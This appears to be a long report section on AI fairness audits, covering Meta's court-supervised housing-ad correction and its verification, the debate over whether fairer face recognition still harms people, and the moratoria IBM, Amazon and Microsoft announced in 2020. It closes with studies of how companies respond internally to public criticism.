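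There is no evidence that Meta took advantage of this gap. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced that VRS would operate on all housing ads, so the gap was in how many of them had to meet the limits. Meta's own compliance figures also weakly suggest that it did not exploit the gap. Between May and August 2024, 85.5 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10 percent limit for race, compared with 83.8 percent of all housing ads with at least 300. Larger ads did slightly better at that cut-off, but the figures do not separate out the very largest campaigns.

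The last gap is that the settlement lets Meta meet its targets by evening out delivery while showing an ad to fewer people, because it does not require Meta to maintain the total number of impressions. In the example of Ben and Anna, showing the flat to neither would satisfy the targets as well as showing it to both. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad get at least as many impressions with VRS as without it, and changing how Meta prices such ads so that the company bears part of the cost.

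### Jobs and credit

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta volunteered to do more. According to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022), Roy Austin Jr., the company's vice-president of civil rights, wrote that Meta would also use the new delivery system for job and credit ads, and would withdraw the Special Ad Audience tool from all three categories. He said the aim was to make the people who see a housing ad better reflect those who could have seen it. Tests by Imana's team indicate that the system does this for ads declared as housing.

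They do not bear it out for jobs and credit. The researchers took the hair ad and declared it as a job ad, then as a credit ad, on three audiences each:

| How the researchers declared the hair ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not declared (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Credit or job ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above 10 percent under the job and credit labels, close to the result with no correction. The comparison used the same hair product ad each time, so the ad's content cannot easily explain why the housing label worked and the other two hardly did. But a test of a single hair product ad cannot show how large the difference is for real job ads, which may start out less skewed.

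The most likely explanation is that Meta set looser limits for ads that no court was checking. The law didn't require it to meet its housing-ad targets for other ads, and Imana and colleagues call on it to publish whatever targets it uses for them. Someone who read only Austin's statement would reasonably have assumed that Meta treated job ads the same way as housing ads.

VRS also did not cover education ads, although the 2024 audit had found signs of racial bias in their delivery. The system evidently could have balanced them, since it did so in 2025 when the researchers labelled two education ads as housing. Meta did extend its special rules to other ads in January 2025, when its *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* widened the credit category to include financial products and services in general. Imana's team expected VRS to cover these too, but did not test whether it worked any better for them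 than it had for credit.

### What the paid reviewer could check

The settlement required an outside reviewer to verify that Meta met its housing targets. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse's work was a commissioned audit by this report's definitions, though it had more safeguards than most. The reviewer could not be a firm that had already worked on the case for either side. It could request any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle the dispute if Meta refused.

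Every four months Meta reported the share of housing ads that met the limits, and Guidehouse recalculated it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June, covers January to April of that year. Guidehouse's October review, which has the same title, covers May to August. For housing ads with at least 300 impressions, they give these figures:

| Limit on variance | Share of ads required | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
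|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, though in early 2024 it met the 10 percent limit for race by only 1.3 percentage points. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse used Meta's totals for each ad. If Meta had miscounted the impressions that went to Black users, both calculations would have contained the same mistake.

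Guidehouse did not have records of individual impressions, so it created artificial data to check how Meta sampled users and how much the results depended on Meta's estimates of race. While looking into the results of this test, Meta discovered that a software fault had made some of its samples too small, and it fixed the fault in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because their advertisers had also declared them under a second category. It recalculated the figures with those ads included, and Meta still met the targets.

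Meta's privacy protections made its results harder to check. Meta adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race. Imana and colleagues question whether this is necessary, since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate with a public method. They also object that Meta did not tell anyone, even the reviewer, how much noise it adds or how often. However, Guidehouse states that Meta's agreement with the government on the targets defines the noise parameters. Either way, an outsider who gets a different result from Meta's cannot easily tell whether noise is the reason.

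Guidehouse's main task was to verify the agreed targets. It did not run test ads and received no information about costs, so it could not have discovered that VRS made ads more expensive. The two kinds of audit complemented each other. Guidehouse's figures covered real housing ads nationwide but relied on Meta's counts, while Imana's team chose what to measure but tested only six ads in one state.

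### After the court's oversight ended

The four-monthly reviews, Meta's duty to run VRS and the court's power to enforce both ended with the settlement on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024. It is also unclear what the later reviews found.

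On 9 July 2026, Meta's policy still required housing, job and finance advertisers to declare their ads and accept restricted targeting, according to *Provision record*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy covers only what advertisers may choose, so it does not show whether Meta still adjusts their bids afterwards.

The government would also find it harder to threaten Meta again. When Meta put VRS into use in January 2023, the government gave up the claims it had held against the company up to June 2022. It could presumably still sue over later discrimination, but it would need new evidence. Outsiders could collect some of that evidence by repeating the 2025 experiment. If an ad declared as housing now reaches the same skewed audience as an identical ad that isn't declared, Meta has probably switched off or weakened the correction.

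## Can a fairer product still be the wrong product?

Most people looking for a home would be glad to see more housing ads, so the beneficiaries are easy to identify when Meta distributes those ads more evenly. Face recognition is a harder case, because the people it recognizes least accurately may not want it to get better at recognizing them. Some critics argue that an audit that improves such a product can do harm.

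### Who gains from better recognition?

In August 2017, six months before Gender Shades appeared, the software developer Hassein (2017) asked in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* who would benefit from software that could reliably identify Black people. He had heard Buolamwini describe wearing a white mask so that a program would find her face, and he sympathised, but his main concern was police surveillance. Baltimore's police had used face recognition to identify people who joined the uprising after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man injured in police custody. Half of American adults were already in a police face recognition database. Hassein concluded that Black people had no reason to help the state recognise them, and that campaigners could instead demand a ban on police use of such unreliable technology.

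In The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* (2019), Zoé Samudzi responded to the argument that better software would mean fewer wrongful arrests. She wrote that American police regularly arrest Black people for "fitting the description", and that more accurate software would not reform the prison system behind those arrests. She also cited apartheid South Africa, where the government photographed Black people for the passbooks it used to control their movements. It used a Polaroid camera with a flash boosted by 42 percent to make up for the extra light that darker skin absorbs. This corrected a bias in photography and gave the government better pictures of the people it was tracking.

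An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, uses the term "predatory inclusion" for programmes that include people but harm them more than they help. Its examples include homeless Black people in Los Angeles and Atlanta who exchanged face scans for $5 gift cards.

The two sides would disagree about a hypothetical case in which police run photos of 1,000 Black protesters through a facial recognition search. The old software identifies 600 of them correctly, wrongly matches 50 to people who were not there, and finds no match for the other 350. The repaired version identifies 900 correctly, gets 5 wrong, and finds no match for 95. With the repair, 45 fewer people are wrongly suspected, and police can identify 300 more protesters. If the photos showed kidnappers, almost everyone would count both changes as gains. A benchmark cannot distinguish these cases because it scores every correct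 match as a success.

### A fair algorithm for a monstrous purpose

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that work on bias diverts attention from whether a system should exist. *Fitting the description* (2020) also puts that question first for face recognition and predictive policing.

The best-known statement of the argument that a fairer product can still be the wrong one is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), about a fictional company that turns old people into food. Its algorithm uses social media and communications data to find people with few friends, a vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The company invites researchers to audit the system, and they find that it selects 44.6 percent of white cisgender men but only 0.7 percent of non-binary people from Hawaiian and Pacific Islander backgrounds. The engineers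 add data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the groups the system had overlooked.

After this repair, the selection rates for all 30 groups lie between 41.2 and 56.9 percent, and the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 43.9 to 15.7 points. It shrank because every other group's rate rose while the rate for white cisgender men stayed at 44.6 percent. The simple average across the groups rose from 9 to about 50 percent. An auditor who reported only the gap would call this progress. The researchers also get the company to give each person ten seconds to object to the drone, which they count as accountability.

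Near the end, Keyes and colleagues state the objection they want readers to raise, that such an audit "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to language models. It mocks research on making AI reflect many people's values by imagining a product that can choose its victims according to any society's values.

The satire works because its product has no good use. It shows that equal treatment alone cannot make a product acceptable. Judging whether face recognition is also unacceptable requires a separate argument, because the same search can find a missing child or a protester.

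In *Saving Face*, auditors including Raji, Buolamwini and Gebru warned that audits like theirs can make a harmful task seem normal, and gave gender classification as an example. Software that labels everyone male or female can reinforce stereotypes even when the label is correct, and it excludes people who are neither. An auditor who presses for gender classification that works equally well for all groups may give the impression that companies should be classifying gender at all.

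The auditors were also uneasy about how lawmakers used their results. Several bills and accompanying memos recommended using audits such as Gender Shades, or NIST's benchmarks, to help decide whether to approve face software or place it under a moratorium. *Saving Face* argues that an audit can be a reason to halt a product but cannot by itself justify using one. A good result shows only that the auditors did not find the particular fault they looked for.

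### Errors injure people now

The first reply is that people are already suffering from the errors. In a University at Buffalo article (2024), Ifeoma Nwogu pointed to people of colour whom police had misidentified with face recognition, some of whom then faced arrest and charges, including for murder. According to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026), the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect matches, one in Maryland in April 2026 and one in Florida that June. A ban would also have prevented these arrests, so this is mainly an argument for repairs where no ban is likely soon.

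NIST found that false matches in facial recognition vary more between groups than missed matches do. This weakens Hassein's suggestion that poor recognition might give Black people some temporary cover from the state, which would be true if the software simply missed them. Someone whom the software recognises badly may get little cover and run a greater risk of being mistaken for somebody else.

Another reply to the critics is that lawmakers who are unmoved by a moral argument about surveillance may act on proof that a product malfunctions, especially on them. The ACLU had this advantage when it tested Rekognition on photos of members of Congress, and the bills that cited Gender Shades suggest that error rates did influence lawmakers. But a lawmaker who objects only to errors has no objection left once they are fixed. The British government's plan to give police new software "without bias"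 is close to what the critics feared.

Raji and Buolamwini did not consider equal error rates sufficient for justice. Their re-audit warned that threats to privacy and civil liberties would remain as the gaps in error rates narrowed, and Buolamwini called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police however accurate it became. The charge of diversion therefore fits them poorly and better fits the companies and officials who looked only at error rates.

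Buolamwini also distinguishes algorithmic audits from evocative audits. An algorithmic audit, such as Gender Shades, measures how a system performs for different groups. An evocative audit makes an audience feel what a failure does to a person, as her white mask did. A measured error rate suggests that the remedy is to lower it, but the mask leaves the remedy open. Hassein was moved by the mask and still decided that he did not want the software to recognize him.

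### What three companies promised in June 2020

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which had been through public audits, announced limits on their sales of facial recognition. That would be surprising if repairs made a product respectable and therefore easier to sell. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May, and protests against racism and police violence had spread across the United States.

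| Company | Date | What it promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June | To stop offering "general purpose" face recognition and analysis software | The meaning of "general purpose" |
| Amazon | 10 June | To suspend police use of its face recognition for one year | Use by groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims |
| Microsoft | 11 June | Not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law, grounded in human rights, governs it | Sales to police in other countries |

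IBM announced its decision in a letter to five members of Congress, in which its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, named George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor. He wrote that IBM opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use face recognition (IBM, 2020). Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called the decision the boldest move yet by a big technology company. But IBM had taken face recognition out of its public service nine months earlier. It also planned to keep supporting existing customers, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

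In two short paragraphs, Amazon said that Congress seemed ready to regulate face recognition and that a year might give lawmakers enough time. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made his company's pledge in a video interview. Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reports that he also said Microsoft was not supplying face recognition to any US police department. The pledge therefore ended no existing sales of that kind.

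The protests are the most likely explanation for the timing. Amazon had defended Rekognition for almost two years after the ACLU's test, then changed its policy sixteen days after Floyd's murder. It did not say why it acted then (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*).

Amazon was already under pressure before the murder. The ACLU had led a coalition against police sales since 2018 (ACLU, 2020). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* quotes Isedua Oribhabor of the digital rights group Access Now, who pointed to years of pressure from investors as well as campaigners. Amazon's shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, two days after the murder.

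The audits may help explain why the companies chose to restrict face recognition rather than other products. IBM sold the police many other things, including software for predicting crime, and Krishna's letter recommended body cameras and data analytics. Gender Shades had made the errors of face recognition famous, and Consumer Reports presented IBM's exit alongside the audit's figures for darker-skinned women. Krishna did not mention Gender Shades, but he did ask for police AI to be tested for bias, with audits and published results. Face recognition may also have simply been the easiest product for IBM to give up.

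Many campaigners distrusted the announcements. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt" (quoted in Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). Greer expected the company to spend the year making its software more accurate and then lobby for lenient rules. The artist and scholar Hiba Ali called the moratoria a tactic to protect a false public image, and pointed out that police already had such technology and were using it on protesters. An article excerpted in Statewatch's *Beyond Bias* called the pauses a win for activists, but arguably also a publicity stunt.

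When the year ended, Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely. In a statement published by the ACLU of Washington (2021), ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler welcomed the extension but said the threat from police use had not changed. The extension counts against the idea that Amazon was only waiting for the protests to pass. The pledges' wording determines how much they restricted in practice.

### IBM's contract with the Home Office

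The campaign group Privacy International questioned IBM's wording at once, asking in *IBM (not) ending facial recognition* (June 2020) whether "general purpose" left the company free to sell customised products.

Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office for a platform to match fingerprints and faces. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, IBM would start with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration purposes and finally for law enforcement. Officials would be able to compare one person's photo with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM had described this kind of search as the type of face recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

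IBM denied that the platform conflicted with its promise. A spokesman said it was not general purpose and did not carry out mass surveillance. According to IBM, it helped police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored photos and fingerprints, and it could not accept video, which picking faces out of a crowd would typically require. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no search of one face against many was compatible with human rights law.

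Critics don't need a claim that wide to fault IBM, since its own statement of September 2020 is enough to make the contract look like a retreat. It is harder to say whether the contract broke the June promise. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* found that an IBM policy paper did not specifically define the term "general purpose", and observed that defining it now would look like changing the rules after the fact. A product built for one government can fall outside the term. But few people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving face recognition would have expected it to build a police search three years later.

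### Amazon and the FBI

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in an inventory of AI systems published by the US Justice Department. The FBI was using it in a project named Tyr. The entry described plans to customise the software to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos.

Amazon denied that this broke its moratorium, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The company said that it had barred police departments only from comparing faces in connection with criminal investigations, and that Rekognition does many other things. That is partly fair, because Rekognition has separate functions for finding objects and analysing faces, so the FBI could search for guns without analysing faces. The inventory did not mention face recognition, and the FBI declined to comment.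 When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies at all, Amazon's reply mentioned only "police departments".

The announcement of 10 June 2020 did not limit the moratorium to criminal investigations. Computer Weekly found that limit in archived copies of Rekognition's terms from 26 June onwards, while a copy from 24 June did not mention the moratorium. Amazon therefore put a narrower promise into its terms than the one it had announced about two weeks earlier, and did not invent the limit in 2024 to excuse the FBI. In the terms, Amazon also tells law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose publicly how they use face recognition, so it evidently expected some of them to go on using the product.

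Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has made a more serious accusation. Documents from his case against the company allege that Britain's Police National Database used Rekognition on millions of custody photos. Amazon denies breaking the moratorium, and nobody had verified the documents when Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* appeared. The database's known face search used Cognitec's software, which is a reason for caution, though the database could also have used a second system.

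Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition does not cover military use. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The documents do not show that the software determined any particular arrest. Amazon's cloud business said that it could not see what customers did with its services, and the Israeli military declined to comment. If Amazon cannot see such uses, it would also struggle to know whether a police force was following the moratorium.

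### Microsoft withdraws the classifier it had repaired

Microsoft's gender classifier is the best test of whether fixing a product makes it harder to withdraw. By October 2019 the classifier was almost perfectly accurate on the *Saving Face* benchmark. Microsoft still announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw the classifier, along with tools that estimated a person's age and emotional state and detected smiles, hair and makeup. It closed the tools to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

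For emotions, the company said that researchers do not agree on what an emotion is and that a facial expression does not reveal the same feeling in every region, population and situation. For sensitive traits generally, it said that customers could use the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Better accuracy would not remove any of those dangers. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, wrote that AI systems must be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve", as Fortune (2022) reports. Critics of fairness work had been asking companies to apply that test.

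*Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (Hill, 2022) linked Microsoft's decision to years of complaints from activists and academics that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive and should not be sold. Microsoft said it had worked with researchers inside and outside the company. It withdrew the accurate gender tool and the far less accurate age tool together, which suggests that error rates did not determine the decision. In this case, auditing and repairing the product did not prevent a later debate about whether it should exist. A critic could still argue that the 2018 repair helped keep the classifier on sale for another four years.

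The withdrawal was partial, since Microsoft kept these abilities for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. In Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, researchers who study emotion recognition did not consider the announcement a decisive victory and advised reading it carefully because it concerned open-ended access for outside developers.

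Microsoft also kept offering face recognition, the task that worried Hassein, but customers now had to apply for it and describe how they intended to use it. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft said in a later report that it had refused a California police department that wanted to identify people in real time with body-worn and dashboard cameras.

As of 2026, Microsoft still prohibits use of its face recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. That ban does not mention federal agencies. Microsoft also bars police everywhere from using real-time recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. But it permits searches to help prosecute or defend a suspect police have already caught, to find missing people, and in emergencies. Microsoft now accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, which makes misuse less likely and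 an outside audit much harder.

### Bans, and the suppliers who stayed

A city can go further than a supplier because it can ban its own police from using the software, whichever company makes it. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had adopted bans by the time *Saving Face* appeared. The paper credits coordinated campaigns, such as an ACLU drive for community control over police surveillance, and notes that several states had begun to regulate the technology. These campaigns ran alongside the audits of 2018 and 2019, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed, but the campaigns show that activists could publicise errors and still win a ban. However, a city's ban does not bind the FBI or other cities' police.

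Police who lost one supplier could turn to others. In 2020 Privacy International named Huawei and Facewatch among the companies seeking business with police. Cognitec and Idemia also stayed in the market.

Companies can also add face recognition to equipment that a city bought for another purpose. In September 2026 a supplier called Vidizmo was advertising software that searches for faces in footage exported from Flock's number-plate cameras (Kimery, 2026, *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data*). A city that considered only what the cameras did when it bought them would have missed this use.

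Five Democratic members of Congress reintroduced a national moratorium on biometric surveillance on 25 September 2026. According to Mills, their bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make certain federal grants to states depend on matching bans. Kimery (2026) explains in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that federal agencies could use such a system only if Congress explicitly authorised it. Congress could therefore refuse even a system that was equally accurate for everyone. Microsoft is still waiting for a national law before selling to American police, as it said in 2020 that it would.

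## What happens inside a company after public criticism?

Suppose the campaigners who tested the selfie-matching software publish their finding that it wrongly rejects 12 percent of darker-skinned women. A journalist asks the company's press office for comment. Lawyers check the reply, and somebody asks the ethics team, if there is one, whether the figure is right. A product manager decides whether engineers should work on the fault, and any repair reaches customers in a later release. The complaint can stall at any of these steps, and outsiders usually see only the press office's reply and the release.

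Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed 267 others. Teams often learned of serious faults from customers' complaints or the news. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". About half of the survey respondents rated it very or extremely accurate that their team often found serious faults only after release. Interviewees said their teams looked for security problems in advance but for unfairness mainly after somebody complained.

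### The press office and the lawyers

A company is more likely to respond to criticism that reaches many people. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, found many cases in which the owner responded only after the criticism became more visible. In one case, US Senator Ron Wyden questioned a department about a tool's racial bias immediately after a news story. Because the study examined abandoned algorithms, it cannot show how often highly visible criticism fails.

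In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies, and all of them named fear of bad press as a major reason for working on fairness. But the same fear can keep a company quiet about that work. An employee of a social media company said it was working on fairness but was too scared to talk about it publicly, or to do anything that would make the work visible, in case someone criticised the attempt. A company like that could fix a product because of an audit without ever saying so.

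Another interviewee told Wang and colleagues that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak suit can expose embarrassing documents if it gets far enough that the company must hand over evidence. This gives a legal department a reason to want faults repaired, but perhaps also to discourage staff from writing them down. The interviewees in these studies were mostly engineers, researchers and managers, so their accounts of lawyers and press officers are second-hand.

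### Decoupling

Organisation theorists have an older explanation for how a company can respond to criticism without changing its product. In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that an organisation survives partly by doing its work well and partly by having the departments, job titles and procedures that society expects. These aims can conflict. For example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money.

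An organisation facing such a conflict can let its daily work differ from its formal policy, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Admitting the conflict would undermine the structures that make the organisation look respectable. Managers delegate the awkward work to professionals, keep the goals vague and avoid collecting data on whether the work succeeds. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which try to ignore information on cure rates. Staff settle practical problems informally, so getting along with people becomes a valuable skill.

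A company's ethics work can be decoupled from its products without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations depend on the confidence and good faith of their staff and the public. An ethics team and the executives who set it up can all believe in its work even if the product doesn't change. A critic who infers ethics washing from an unchanged product may therefore be wrong about the company's motives.

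The theory also suggests why an audit can help. Meyer and Rowan noted that customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but can much less easily discredit a high school graduate. A benchmark makes software more like the car, because anyone who runs the benchmark can see whether errors have fallen. That would help explain why Microsoft and Amazon did well on gender classification, which auditors had measured, but much worse on age, which they had not.

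Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to technology companies in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. (Sanna Ali, the lead author, is not the Ali whose team tested Facebook's ad delivery.) They draw on later work that separates two forms of decoupling. A company may announce fairness reviews and not hold them, or it may hold them all without making the product fairer. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics especially prone to the second form, because its results are hard to measure and its values differ from those of the rest of the business.

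### When procedures become proof

Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology, studied how courts judge such procedures. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about how employers should comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, which spread from one organisation to the next. Lawyers assured employers that these structures would protect them, then presented the structures to judges as signs of fair treatment. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what counts as obeying it.

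In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had such structures. Judges were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on something they could not observe, such as the employer's intent.

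*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that, in the same set of opinions, employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining them. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Some of the employees who lost may have had weaker cases, which a statistical analysis of opinions can't fully rule out. But the procedures often deserved less trust than judges gave them. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, while hiring and promotion goals that employers were held accountable for increased their numbers in management.

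Meta's housing settlement resembles those goals because it set numerical targets that a court could enforce. An ethics committee with no target to meet is closer to the training programmes, but such structures are not necessarily all useless. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on the subject, one question for future research is under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

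### The principles of 2018

Microsoft and IBM both published new commitments in 2018, the year Gender Shades named them. IBM published principles for trust and transparency in May. Microsoft had an internal committee, Aether, to advise its leaders on AI ethics, and in December it published six principles for its work on face recognition.

Both companies released their improved gender classifiers before they published these principles, which limits how much the principles could have contributed to the repairs. Aether could have influenced Microsoft's repair, though the company credited technical changes in its announcement.

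Microsoft withdrew its gender and emotion tools in 2022 when it introduced a new internal standard for responsible AI, so in that case the formal policy did change the products. But IBM's promise about "general purpose" face recognition was vague enough to allow its Home Office contract. Meyer and Rowan expected vague goals to provide this kind of flexibility.

Companies can also redefine the problem in their guidance for customers. *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics* (Chi, Lurie and Mulligan, 2021) analysed 46 public documents from Google, Microsoft and the business software company Salesforce. The documents often treated diversity as a property of a dataset or a set of test users, and seldom mentioned civil rights. One Google guidebook described users in a certain region who rejected suggestions of meat at a time of year when their religion forbade it. It presented this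 as a "context error" that better personalisation could fix, in particular by collecting users' location data.

The companies presented themselves as experts but left customers to decide whom their systems should protect. Microsoft, for instance, asked engineers who used its fairness software to identify which groups were at risk and label the relevant traits "sensitive features". There is a practical case for this, because a company that sells a general tool cannot foresee every use, and Chi and colleagues accept that engineers need concepts they can work with. But if the tool treats people unfairly, the supplier can blame the customer's choices. The researchers also warn that regulators may come to treat having such procedures as evidence that a company is obeying the law, as judges did with employers. Their study covers only what companies wrote, and engineers may have done more or less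 than the documents advised.

### What ethics staff can do

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at large technology and consulting firms. They had contacted more than 150, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

Most interviewees described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but the interviewees seldom had the authority to require a change. Product managers controlled the time and money, and prioritised launching on schedule. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay the launch. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made it harder to keep allies.

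A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that fairness problems rarely came up there, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a complaint can easily reach an ethics team without reaching the people who manage the product.

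Without a formal process, the person who finds a fault bears the risk of reporting it. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. People from marginalised groups often felt more pressure to speak up. Many interviewees cited what had happened to Timnit Gebru.

Gebru, co-author of Gender Shades, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. These two cases cannot show how Google treats internal critics in general, but a senior post and an international reputation were not enough to win such a dispute, and other ethics staff evidently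 noticed.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with stronger rules, which required an assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, heard similar accounts from some of the 22 responsible AI advocates they interviewed. One described a review committee that could stop a product from shipping until it met a minimum standard. Sixteen of the 22 worked at a single large company, which also employed two of the researchers. Sharing an employer probably made the conversations more candid, though people who call themselves advocates may see more resistance than their colleagues would.

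Even with such rules, the advocates had to persuade product teams that a policy applied to them and help them work out how to follow it. Some avoided the words "responsible AI" because the term put people off. Only eight of the 22 had this work in their job descriptions. Others did it on top of their normal duties, and several found it so draining that they doubted they could continue.

### Why a willing team may choose a narrow repair

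If the product manager agrees to fix the selfie software, the engineers still have to find the cause. Holstein and colleagues found that teams often struggled to tell whether to change the model, collect more data or adjust the output. Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix such a fault, 73 percent said they had collected more training data. This can be slow guesswork, and one developer sometimes waited two weeks to learn whether the team had collected enough.

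Engineers also fear breaking something else. A change that improves a product on average can make it worse for some customers, and those customers notice. Several teams therefore preferred many small "band-aid" fixes to repairing the underlying cause. One team found that its image-captioning software often labelled women doctors as nurses, and replaced both words with "healthcare professional". That removed the insult, but the software no longer identified anyone as a doctor. Interviewees said that blocking certain outputs sometimes created new unfairness for other users.

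Google's long block on the word "gorilla" looks less strange in light of these accounts. A company may choose a narrow fix to deflect critics, but a cautious engineer might also choose one because a launch date is approaching. There is also little reward for doing more. Only 21 percent of the survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36 percent said it gave none. These figures date from 2018, and the researchers recruited partly through teams that had already received bad press, so their interviewees may have been unusually motivated.

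### Outside criticism as leverage

Employees who already want a fix can use an audit to get it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, six of the 16 practitioners said it was useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready. One called this the most effective argument. Advocates in the study by Duran and colleagues used embarrassing incidents from their own companies in the same way, telling product teams what had gone wrong and how to avoid a repeat. The public Salesforce documents that Chi and colleagues examined linked to articles about the Google Photos incident.

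An audit can also supply evidence that staff lack the time or data to produce. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred examples of a fault would make it much easier to get coworkers to accept that it was real and fix it. Engineers who spoke to the ethics staff in Ali's study wanted to know what score they had to reach, which was often unclear, and a published error rate at least gives them a figure to improve on.

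Staff without such evidence may have to argue that their work will increase profit. According to *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), several practitioners had to justify testing for bias by promising to improve the company's performance metrics. Fairness often had little to do with those metrics, and the company might drop the work if the argument failed. Managers do recognise bad publicity as harmful to the company.

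If employees can win internal support by pointing to another company's failure, an audit may change products the auditors never tested. The audit's effect would then be harder to detect, because unnamed rivals would improve too. IBM, which the audit named, was already building a new classifier when the auditors wrote to it, and the audit may have given employees there leverage as well.

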